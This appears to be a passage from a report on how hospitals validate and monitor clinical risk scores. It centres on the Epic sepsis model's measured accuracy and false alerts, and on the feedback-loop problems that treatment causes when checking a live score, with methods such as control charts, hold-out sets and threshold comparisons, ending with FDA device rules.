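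Epic's software reads new vital signs and test results from the patient's record and turns them into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

In a hypothetical ward, one nurse looks after six patients, including Maria and Neil. Maria's pulse is fast because she is in pain, and this pushes her sepsis score over the threshold. Neil has an early infection that has not yet raised his score. The nurse leaves Neil and spends ten minutes checking Maria's temperature and blood pressure and discussing her with a doctor. The check does little for Maria, and in that time the nurse might have noticed that Neil was getting worse.

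### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic developed version 1 on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It was a regression model with about 50 inputs, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was "correct 63% of the time", but an AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how often it is right. At a threshold of 6, the results were:

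| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model generated alerts for 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It produced about seven false alerts for every true one, and many of the true ones gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

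### Predicting what doctors already suspected

Version 1's inputs included medication orders, as Epic's director of nursing explained in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. An antibiotic order is a good predictor of sepsis because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, but it is a poor basis for a warning because the doctor already suspects one.

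Suppose Neil's doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. The order raises his score enough to trigger an alert at 2:15, and at 3 pm he meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that compares the time of the alert with the time he met the criteria would credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis 15 minutes before the alert.

Epic's choice of outcome added to the problem. According to Tech Brew, the company trained the model to predict when doctors would bill for sepsis treatment, which does not always coincide with the first symptoms. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the model was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing". In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition of sepsis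 too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan and looked for the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then recalculated the model's accuracy with fewer and fewer of the later scores:

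| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Version 1 did no better than guessing when tested only on predictions made before doctors acted. Its AUROC fell by 0.15 under this restriction, partly because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues applied the same restriction to a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The larger drop for version 1 suggests that it also relied partly on doctors' orders.

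### Epic's reply

Epic said that the 2021 study had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company argued the low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

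Epic has a point about thresholds, because a team that exists to check deteriorating patients can deal with more false alerts than a nurse with six people to look after. But a higher threshold reduces false alerts by flagging fewer patients, so it would have missed more than 67% of the cases. The threshold of 6 was also within the range that Epic recommended. Singh said many institutions used 5 or 6 in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, which is about a surge of alerts in 2020. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* summarises another study, which gives Epic some support. Version 1 was more accurate than older, simpler scores at the highest thresholds, but it missed more cases and was slower to flag them.

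Michigan's results were not unusual. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of version 1 at 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, compared with Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83. Two of the three studies covered overlapping periods at Michigan, so they are not fully independent. The third covered nine hospitals elsewhere, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions would have the most use for a good warning, but Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse there.

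Patel and colleagues also found that Epic's scores for readmission and end-of-life care were less accurate than the company had reported. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care, performed about as well as reported, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with Epic's figure of 0.80.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The company adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* adds that Epic made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

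In August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, but more than 100 organizations still used version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from Epic. The figures do not include the number of hospitals run by the organizations on version 1.

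The same paper reports the largest test of version 2, on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, 7,401 of which involved sepsis. Each system had trained the model on its own patients and then switched its live alerts from version 1 to version 2. Version 1 kept running in silent mode, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold to flag 60% of patients with sepsis.

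| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. But hospitals can't just copy one another's thresholds, because a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but at none of the other three sites. A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee fewer false alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients.

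The hours of warning in the table apply only to patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. They run from the alert to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so version 2 often gave a warning before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. When the researchers judged the model against the time of these orders, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues got less consistent results when they tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. Version 2 may therefore still rely partly on doctors' suspicions at those hospitals.

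The researchers also excluded from the 60% sensitivity figure patients whose sepsis began in the first hour, before their blood count was available, because version 2 can't give a reliable score in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The model flagged 60% of the other 70%, so it gave a useful warning in only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Wong and colleagues (2026) also checked the model's fairness by comparing its AUROC across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major exceptions. However, they counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, those patients don't count as cases, and researchers cannot tell from the audit whether the model missed them too. The care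 management score had a similar problem because it used spending on patients' care as a measure of how ill they were.

A single threshold can also affect age groups very differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about three Boston-area hospitals, evaluated version 2 at a threshold of 25. Among patients under 34, the model flagged only 35% of those with sepsis, though there were just 54 cases. Among patients over 69, it flagged 67% of those with sepsis and 32% of those without it.

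### Counting patients or counting predictions

A patient who stays in hospital for two days gets almost 200 scores, and researchers have to decide how to count them. Most studies evaluate the model per patient, using one score from each stay, usually the highest before sepsis begins. In a per-prediction evaluation, researchers take each score, or the highest from each short period, and check whether sepsis began within a set number of hours afterwards.

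Suppose a hospital checks sepsis scores once an hour. Neil develops sepsis 40 hours after he arrives. His score is above the threshold at hours 5, 6, 7, 36, 37 and 38. Maria never develops sepsis, but her score is above the threshold at ten checks.

Counting per patient gives one true alert, for Neil, and one false alert, for Maria. If we count each prediction instead, with a limit of eight hours, there are three true alerts and 13 false ones. Only Neil's last three high scores are right. His first three came more than a day too early, and all ten of Maria's are wrong.

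Tuttle and colleagues used both methods on 31,951 hospitalizations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Version 2 was running in silent mode and had not been trained on local patients. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient, with six false alerts for every true one, and 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The researchers argue that the per-patient method makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, which leaves out earlier false alerts like Neil's. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so their scores had little time to reach the threshold.

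But counting every prediction can exaggerate the burden. If Maria's score stays high for ten hours, her nurse may get only one alert, or may see the same warning ten times on a screen. A per-patient figure is more useful if the hospital puts flagged patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay, and a per-prediction figure is more useful if staff have to respond to each high score.

### How muting can hide the useful alert

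Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to limit alert fatigue. For example, after one alert about a patient, the software might send no more about that patient for eight hours. Wong and colleagues (2026) simulated this rule and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

Muting can also block an alert that staff need. Suppose Neil's score crosses the threshold at noon because he is dehydrated. A nurse checks him and finds no infection, and the software mutes his alerts until 8 pm. At 5 pm an infection pushes his score back over the threshold, but nobody gets an alert. His sepsis begins at 7 pm, so without muting, staff would have had two hours' warning.

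When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, triggered mutes that silenced later correct alerts. This is plausible because 13.6% of scores reached the threshold in the first two hours after arrival, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Sepsis started within 12 hours of arrival in 72% of cases, so an eight-hour mute that starts in the first two hours covers much of the period when sepsis usually begins.

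A patient may still be protected while alerts are muted, because a nurse who checked him at noon may watch him more closely all afternoon. The simulation could not measure this effect because staff never saw the scores. A hospital could mute alerts for a shorter time, or lift the mute if the score rose sharply, but neither study tested these options.

### What local training changes

Studies of locally trained versions found a much smaller gap between the two ways of counting.

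| Study | Trained on local patients? | AUROC per patient | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (sepsis within 8 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (within 12 hours) |

Local training probably explains part of the difference, but the methods also differed. Tuttle and colleagues left out the first two hours, calculated an AUROC for each later hour of the stay and averaged them, so a patient in hour 10 was compared only with other patients in hour 10. The other two teams appear to have pooled scores from all hours. Because high scores and sepsis are both most common soon after arrival, pooling can raise a model's AUROC just because the model scores new arrivals higher than patients who have been in hospital for days. No study has used the same method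 to compare copies of version 2 with and without local training on the same patients.

Local training does not seem to have solved the problem of false alerts either. At the four health systems, only 3% to 5% of the scores above the threshold came within 12 hours before sepsis began. Staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 high scores to find one that did, about the same as the 25 implied by the results from the model without local training.

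### One set of scores, three definitions of sepsis

Doctors have no single test for sepsis, so the measured accuracy of a sepsis score depends on how researchers define a case. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the Epic model in silent mode for 198,494 hospital visits and checked its scores against three definitions of sepsis. The table gives the positive predictive value (PPV) under each definition, at a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alerts.

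| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same model at the same hospitals, depending on how sepsis was defined. Under SEP-1, the definition that gave the highest AUROC, about 93% of flagged visits would have been false alarms.

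The choice of patients used to test the model matters just as much to ward staff. In 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and many of these people were at such low risk that the model could more easily rank sepsis patients above them. Among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department, version 2's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75, so the AUROC of 0.89 is a poor guide to how well it would work on wards. At the best-balanced threshold for this group, the model flagged 15,419 of 43,247 patients, or 36%, and about four in five of those flagged did not have sepsis.

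### The patients who had no alert

None of these studies measured whether alerts took attention away from other patients. In the tests by Dutta and colleagues and by Tuttle and colleagues, staff never saw the scores. At the four health systems where staff saw the scores, the researchers studied the model's accuracy, not how staff spent their time or whether fewer patients died.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the time at stake. The 6,128 false alerts in the 2021 Michigan study, if each had led to one ten-minute check, would have taken:

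6,128 × 10 minutes / 319 days = 192 minutes, or about 3.2 hours a day.

A large hospital may be able to spare that time, and staff might otherwise have spent some of it on paperwork. But they could have spent some of it with patients like Neil. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms might divert resources from patients with sepsis whom the model has not flagged.

Wards would still get false alerts without Epic's model, however. Guidelines strongly recommend that hospitals screen patients for sepsis, and the simpler scores they could use instead also raise false alarms. According to Wong and colleagues (2026), version 2 of Epic's model outperforms several of these scores. If it produces fewer false alerts for each case it finds, switching to it could give nurses more time for other patients.

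To find out, researchers would have to study the patients who had no alert. They could use times already recorded to compare how long unflagged patients with sepsis waited for antibiotics before and after a hospital turned the alerts on. Delays to other kinds of care would be harder to detect. If Neil had needed help getting to the toilet and fallen while the nurse was with Maria, his record would show the fall but probably not the alert that had called her away.

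## How hospitals monitor a score after it goes live

The University of Michigan could test the Epic sepsis model because it had researchers with the skills and the data to do it. Many hospitals that use risk scores have neither. Monitoring is standard advice, and *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of 19 sets of recommendations, found it in 16 of them. But monitoring is difficult because staff who act on a score change the outcomes that would have shown whether it was right.

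### What hospitals report

In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* one of the first national studies of how hospitals use and check predictive models. In the 2023 survey they used, 65% of 2,425 US hospitals had such models. Most of the models estimated patients' risks, but some helped with scheduling or billing. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of the hospitals with models had checked them for accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

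Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check them. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks also checked more often than those that used them to choose outpatients for follow-up, which is what the care management score does. Nong warns in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) that rural and poorer hospitals often buy models designed for patients very different from their own.

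The federal data brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported the next year's survey results. By then 71% of hospitals used predictive models, and the survey included a new question about monitoring after launch.

| Check reported in 2024 by hospitals with models | At least a few models | All or most models |
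|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Of hospitals in a larger system, 62% monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. Nong and colleagues' figures probably also refer to all or most models, because Chang and colleagues report 63% and 44% on that basis for 2023.

When asked who was accountable for evaluating models, 74% of hospitals named more than one group. Two thirds named a committee for predictive models, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. But each group in a bank has its own job. When a hospital holds several groups accountable, each may assume that another is checking the model.

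These answers are self-reported, with one person, usually the chief information officer, responding for each hospital. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and 18% of respondents with models didn't know how many they monitored. A hospital could truthfully report "evaluation or monitoring" even if it had reviewed a score only once, a month after launch.

The result also depends on which hospitals researchers count. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models ran outside the patient record. It found that 53% monitored most or all of their models and 33% did not do any of the three checks for most of their models.

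Hospitals also differ in what they count as checking. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health care leaders in mid-2026. Some used "validation" to mean making sure a workflow ran properly, while others meant tracking accuracy and bias over time. Black Book Research's *Healthcare Machine Learning Hits Production Scale as Governance Falls Behind* (2026) reports that 76% of 230 leaders in the United States and the European Union said they monitored accuracy, but only 39% said they tracked calibration, 36% subgroups and 32% clinical outcomes. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a market research firm's press release.

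### Silent trials and input checks

A hospital can run a score in silent mode, before anyone sees the results, and count how many patients it would have flagged and how many of them had the outcome it predicts. This can reveal that the score fits local patients poorly, or that its threshold would produce more alerts than the nurses could answer.

In *Evaluation of a Sepsis Alert System at a Veterans Affairs Medical Center*, Roberts, Akbar and colleagues (2024) similarly tested a simple alert based on temperature, breathing and other signs before the hospital introduced it. They examined the alerts for one month's patients and compared the care of patients with and without sepsis to see whether the alert might improve doctors' decisions. A month's trial can't show how an alert will perform the following winter, or how staff will respond to it.

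After a score goes live, the easiest check is on the data going into it. Software can count missing values each day, look for impossible ones and compare the averages with those of previous months. This might catch a laboratory result that a clerk entered in the wrong unit, but only if the value was implausible.

Looking for sudden changes might not have caught the QRISK2 fault. If the software had always missed some patients' arthritis, its count of arthritis patients would have looked steady from month to month. Staff would have had to compare that count with the number in the patients' notes, or work out a sample of scores by hand.

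### Control charts and the alerts of spring 2020

A control chart tracks a quantity over time and triggers an alarm when the quantity passes a set limit. The monitoring team first measures the normal variation, then sets the limit high enough that the quantity will seldom cross it by chance. One common type, the CUSUM chart, adds up small departures from normal.

Suppose a hospital normally has about 50 alerts a day, and nearly always between 35 and 65. A software update then adds five a day. No single day looks unusual, but after 20 days the running total is about 100 above normal, which would be very unlikely by chance.

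Counting alerts can also reveal drift. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from version 1 of the Epic sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
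|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of alerts fell slightly in the first week, so a chart of that number would have shown nothing unusual. The share of patients with an alert was already rising. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

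The cancellations cannot explain the whole rise. Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 3,525 fewer patients than three weeks before it. Even if none of those missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have equaled only 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients, not 21%. The remaining patients must have triggered more alerts than before.

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the sepsis model's accuracy, so it may have been right about many of the patients it flagged. More than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment. A control chart can show that something has changed, but people have to find out what changed and whether it matters.

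The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. It could do this because someone had the authority to turn them off. By contrast, the faulty QRISK2 calculator stayed on for about two weeks after the UK regulator learned of the problem. ECRI, a US non-profit, plans to work with the Food and Drug Administration to track AI devices in hospitals. In November 2026, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

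Counting alerts cannot show that a score is failing when the number of places is fixed. REACH VET always flags the top 0.1% of patients, and the heart failure programme always visits 30, however badly their scores perform. The hospital could instead chart the score of the lowest-ranked patient selected, or the ages and diagnoses of everyone selected. An unexplained change in either would be a reason to investigate.

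### Calibration and the patients passed over

A hospital can check calibration by grouping patients with similar predicted risks and counting how many have the outcome. If 200 patients each have a predicted risk of 20% and the score is well calibrated, the count will usually fall between 29 and 51, so 60 would be a warning. Repeating the check every month can reveal drift, and checking each subgroup separately can reveal errors that don't show up in the overall results.

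A score's accuracy is hard to check in small groups of patients. If 20 patients each have a 20% risk, the number who have the predicted outcome could easily range from one to seven by chance, so the hospital may have to wait most of a year for a useful answer. It also has to allow for repeated testing, because if it checks 20 subgroups every month, one will often look wrong by chance. Wang and colleagues (2024), who studied hospital readmission scores, consider fairness measures a useful routine check for unequal performance but say they don't explain its cause.

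A calibration check would not have revealed that the care management score predicted the wrong outcome, and none of these checks directly identifies displaced patients. To find them, a hospital could ask two clinicians to review the records of the last 20 patients who got a place and the first 20 who missed out, and judge, without seeing the scores, how much each stood to gain from the programme. If the patients who missed out would have gained more, the score is misallocating places.

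This audit could have found Anna, and it could have found sicker Black patients just below the cut-off for care management. For a sepsis alert, the clinicians could check whether patients just below the threshold waited too long for antibiotics. The audit would miss anyone whose score was wrong enough to put them far down the list, so the hospital should also review a few patients chosen at random from lower down.

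### When treatment makes a good score look bad

Suppose that a score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate with usual care. In silent mode, its PPV is 40%. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and staff give every flagged patient a treatment that prevents half of the deteriorations. Only 20 patients deteriorate:

PPV before = 40/100 = 40%; PPV after = (40 − 20)/100 = 20%.

The score still finds at-risk patients as well as it did before, and it has helped protect 20 of them. But a manager who sees its positive predictive value halve might conclude that the score has failed and turn it off.

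The manager could also be right. The PPV would still be 20% if patients or records had changed so that only 20 of the 100 flagged patients were ever going to deteriorate, and the treatment did nothing. The hospital can't tell from the flagged patients' outcomes which explanation is right. If the treatment works but staff stop giving it because of alert fatigue, the PPV will go back up to 40% even though care has gotten worse.

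Calibration has the same problem. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that if a score is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the doctors' treatment decisions did not change, or the changes had no effect on the patients concerned. The proof assumes that nothing else changed. In a real hospital, an influx of sicker patients might hide the benefit of a successful treatment.

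Updating the score can make this problem dangerous. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that a new model fitted to these data estimates the risk patients face while the old score is guiding their care. In the example, the new model would give the 100 patients a risk of 20%. If the threshold for treatment is 30%, it would no longer flag them, and 40 of them would deteriorate.

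Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, tested how well monitoring works under these conditions by simulating a score that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Clinicians in the simulation could book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one, and they usually followed the score. Partway through, the researchers raised some patients' true risk and measured how quickly different control charts detected the change.

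The simplest chart did not account for the effect of the appointments, and its results were erratic across the 12 scenarios. It was the fastest to signal a problem when the risk rose for everyone, partly because treatment had already lowered the positive predictive value (PPV). In some other scenarios it was among the slowest.

Better charts adjust for which flagged patients received an appointment. If only one in five similar flagged patients goes without an appointment, the chart counts that patient five times to estimate what would have happened to all five without one. This works if the records contain everything that affected both the clinicians' choice and the patient's risk. If clinicians skip some appointments because the patients look well, but don't record that reason, the chart will underestimate the risk of flagged patients who go without an appointment. The method also fails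 if clinicians trust the score so much that they give every flagged patient an appointment, because nobody is left for comparison.

Among the adjusted charts, the one that checked for overconfident predictions in particular groups was consistently the best at detecting the change. Randomly varying who got an appointment gave the chart more data on patients with appointments and less on those without, so it helped only when the change affected patients with appointments and slowed detection in other scenarios. These results come from one simulated score, and Feng and colleagues recommend that hospitals simulate their own conditions before choosing a method.

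### When withheld care makes a prediction come true

The opposite problem arises when doctors use a score to decide who is too ill to benefit from treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer people with advanced cancer radiotherapy because of its side effects. It uses tumour growth to predict who will survive six months, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are expected to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients it could help.

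Suppose it has 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with a slow-growing tumour.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, and the AUROC goes up. The AUROC rises because the score predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and without treatment they do much worse, so the score separates the two groups more clearly. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would think its score had improved.

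*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of feedback loops, illustrates the same problem with a score that predicts death. If doctors withdraw intensive treatment from every patient with a very high predicted risk, nearly all of those patients will die, and nobody will know whether some could have survived with it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also worked out what a change in the AUROC would mean in a simple case, where the score uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors treated either everyone or no one before they had the score.

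| Doctors now treat | Before the score, they treated | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

So the same rise in AUROC can occur whether a score helps or harms patients, depending on how doctors treated them before. In numerical experiments, harm occurred even without extreme treatment effects, and in some harmful cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The table can't be applied directly to most hospital scores, because they use many facts about each patient and the patients' previous treatment varied. But it shows why a hospital should have a record of treatment decisions and outcomes from before the launch.

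### Ways to find out, and what they cost

The most direct way to check a live score is to hide it for a random share of patients, called a hold-out set. These patients receive usual care, so their outcomes show how well the score predicts when nobody acts on it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets* argues that hospitals need recent data of this kind to update scores safely.

If the score is useful, hiding it to get this information harms some patients. Suppose a hospital flags 1,000 patients like those in the earlier example each year and hides the score for 100 of them. About 40 of the 100 will deteriorate, compared with 20 if they had received the treatment. A hold-out set of only 25 would reduce the number of extra deteriorations from 20 to five, but the 95% range around a PPV of 40% would widen from about 30–50% to 21–59%.

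Withholding the score for some patients does less harm when treatment is scarce, because the places go to other patients who also benefit. It may do no harm if the score doesn't help anyone, but the hospital often can't know that without a comparison group. That is a good reason to withhold the score for some patients early on and to stop once the benefit is clear.

To test whether a score improves care, and not just whether it predicts well, a hospital can randomise staff instead of patients. Some clinicians see the score, others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test. It also avoids the problem that doctors who see scores for some patients may learn from them and start treating hold-out patients, whose scores are withheld, differently. But it can require a huge number of patients when the outcome is rare, such as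 suicide among veterans.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a smaller test that uses interventions on a set number of cases to find out whether predictions are changing outcomes at all. The answer can change over time, so a hospital would have to repeat the test as part of its monitoring.

Hospitals can check whether acting on a score helps by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold, which places no extra burden on patients. If the threshold is 30%, someone who scores 31% is much like someone who scores 29%, but only the first is flagged. A sudden drop in deteriorations just above the threshold would suggest that acting on the flag helps. The evaluation of REACH VET similarly compared flagged veterans with those just below the threshold. This method can't show whether the score helps patients far above the threshold, and few hospitals will have enough patients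 near the threshold to get an answer quickly. It also fails if clinicians give the same treatment to patients who narrowly miss being flagged.

Expert review is practical even for a small hospital. Clinicians read a sample of records up to the time of the score, with the score and later events hidden, and judge whether each patient needed help. They can notice things that no chart measures, such as a patient who was already receiving the right treatment. But they may disagree, and they can't know for certain what would have happened without treatment.

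The reviews also take time: a sample of 200 takes 50 hours if each record takes 15 minutes. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. Reviewing 200 records a year for each feature would take 3,500 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs, though many of the features probably don't need such a review. Mount Sinai in New York, which has more than 100 AI uses, has a dedicated team that tests the higher-risk ones before launch and monitors them afterwards.

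## Who has to be told when a score is used or is wrong

When a hospital discovers that patients who needed care were overlooked because of its risk score, its legal duties to tell people depend on the country and on whether the score counts as a medical device. Those patients are often the last to hear, and in many cases no rule clearly requires anyone to tell them.

### Six months of blank answers

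A hypothetical hospital scores its ward patients on their risk of deteriorating. The score combines hourly heart rate and oxygen readings with blood results and a short test for confusion. Each day an intensive care nurse visits the ten patients with the highest scores. Ward nurses often leave the confusion test blank for patients who speak little English, because no interpreter is available. Until January, the software estimated the missing answer from the other readings. Then an update from the supplier made it count every blank as normal, which lowered these patients' scores.

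In March, Olga ranks 14th and gets no visit. With the old software she would have ranked seventh. Patrick, who should have been 11th, gets the tenth place.

In July, an analyst runs six months of data through both versions and finds 240 patients like Olga who missed a visit because of the update. Of these, 24 died or went to intensive care. If 18 of them would have done so even with a visit, the update harmed six people, but nobody can tell which six from the 24 records.

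Ward doctors and nurses need to know first that a score is wrong, because they can still protect current patients. The safety office needs to know almost as soon, so that it can start a review of past cases and contact people outside the hospital. Telling both groups falls under ordinary duties of care. The rules on software matter more for telling the supplier, the regulator and other hospitals.

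### When a score is a medical device

US law excludes some decision-support software from its definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance last revised on 29 January. Software must meet four conditions to be excluded. It must not analyse images, signals or patterns, such as a series of repeated readings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

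Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Several of the FDA's examples show how much depends on speed:

| What the software predicts or detects | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Future heart attacks and similar events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| The same events in the next 24 hours | Oversees it as a device |
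| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Death in hospital, from near real-time readings, to guide immediate escalation of care | Oversees it as a device |
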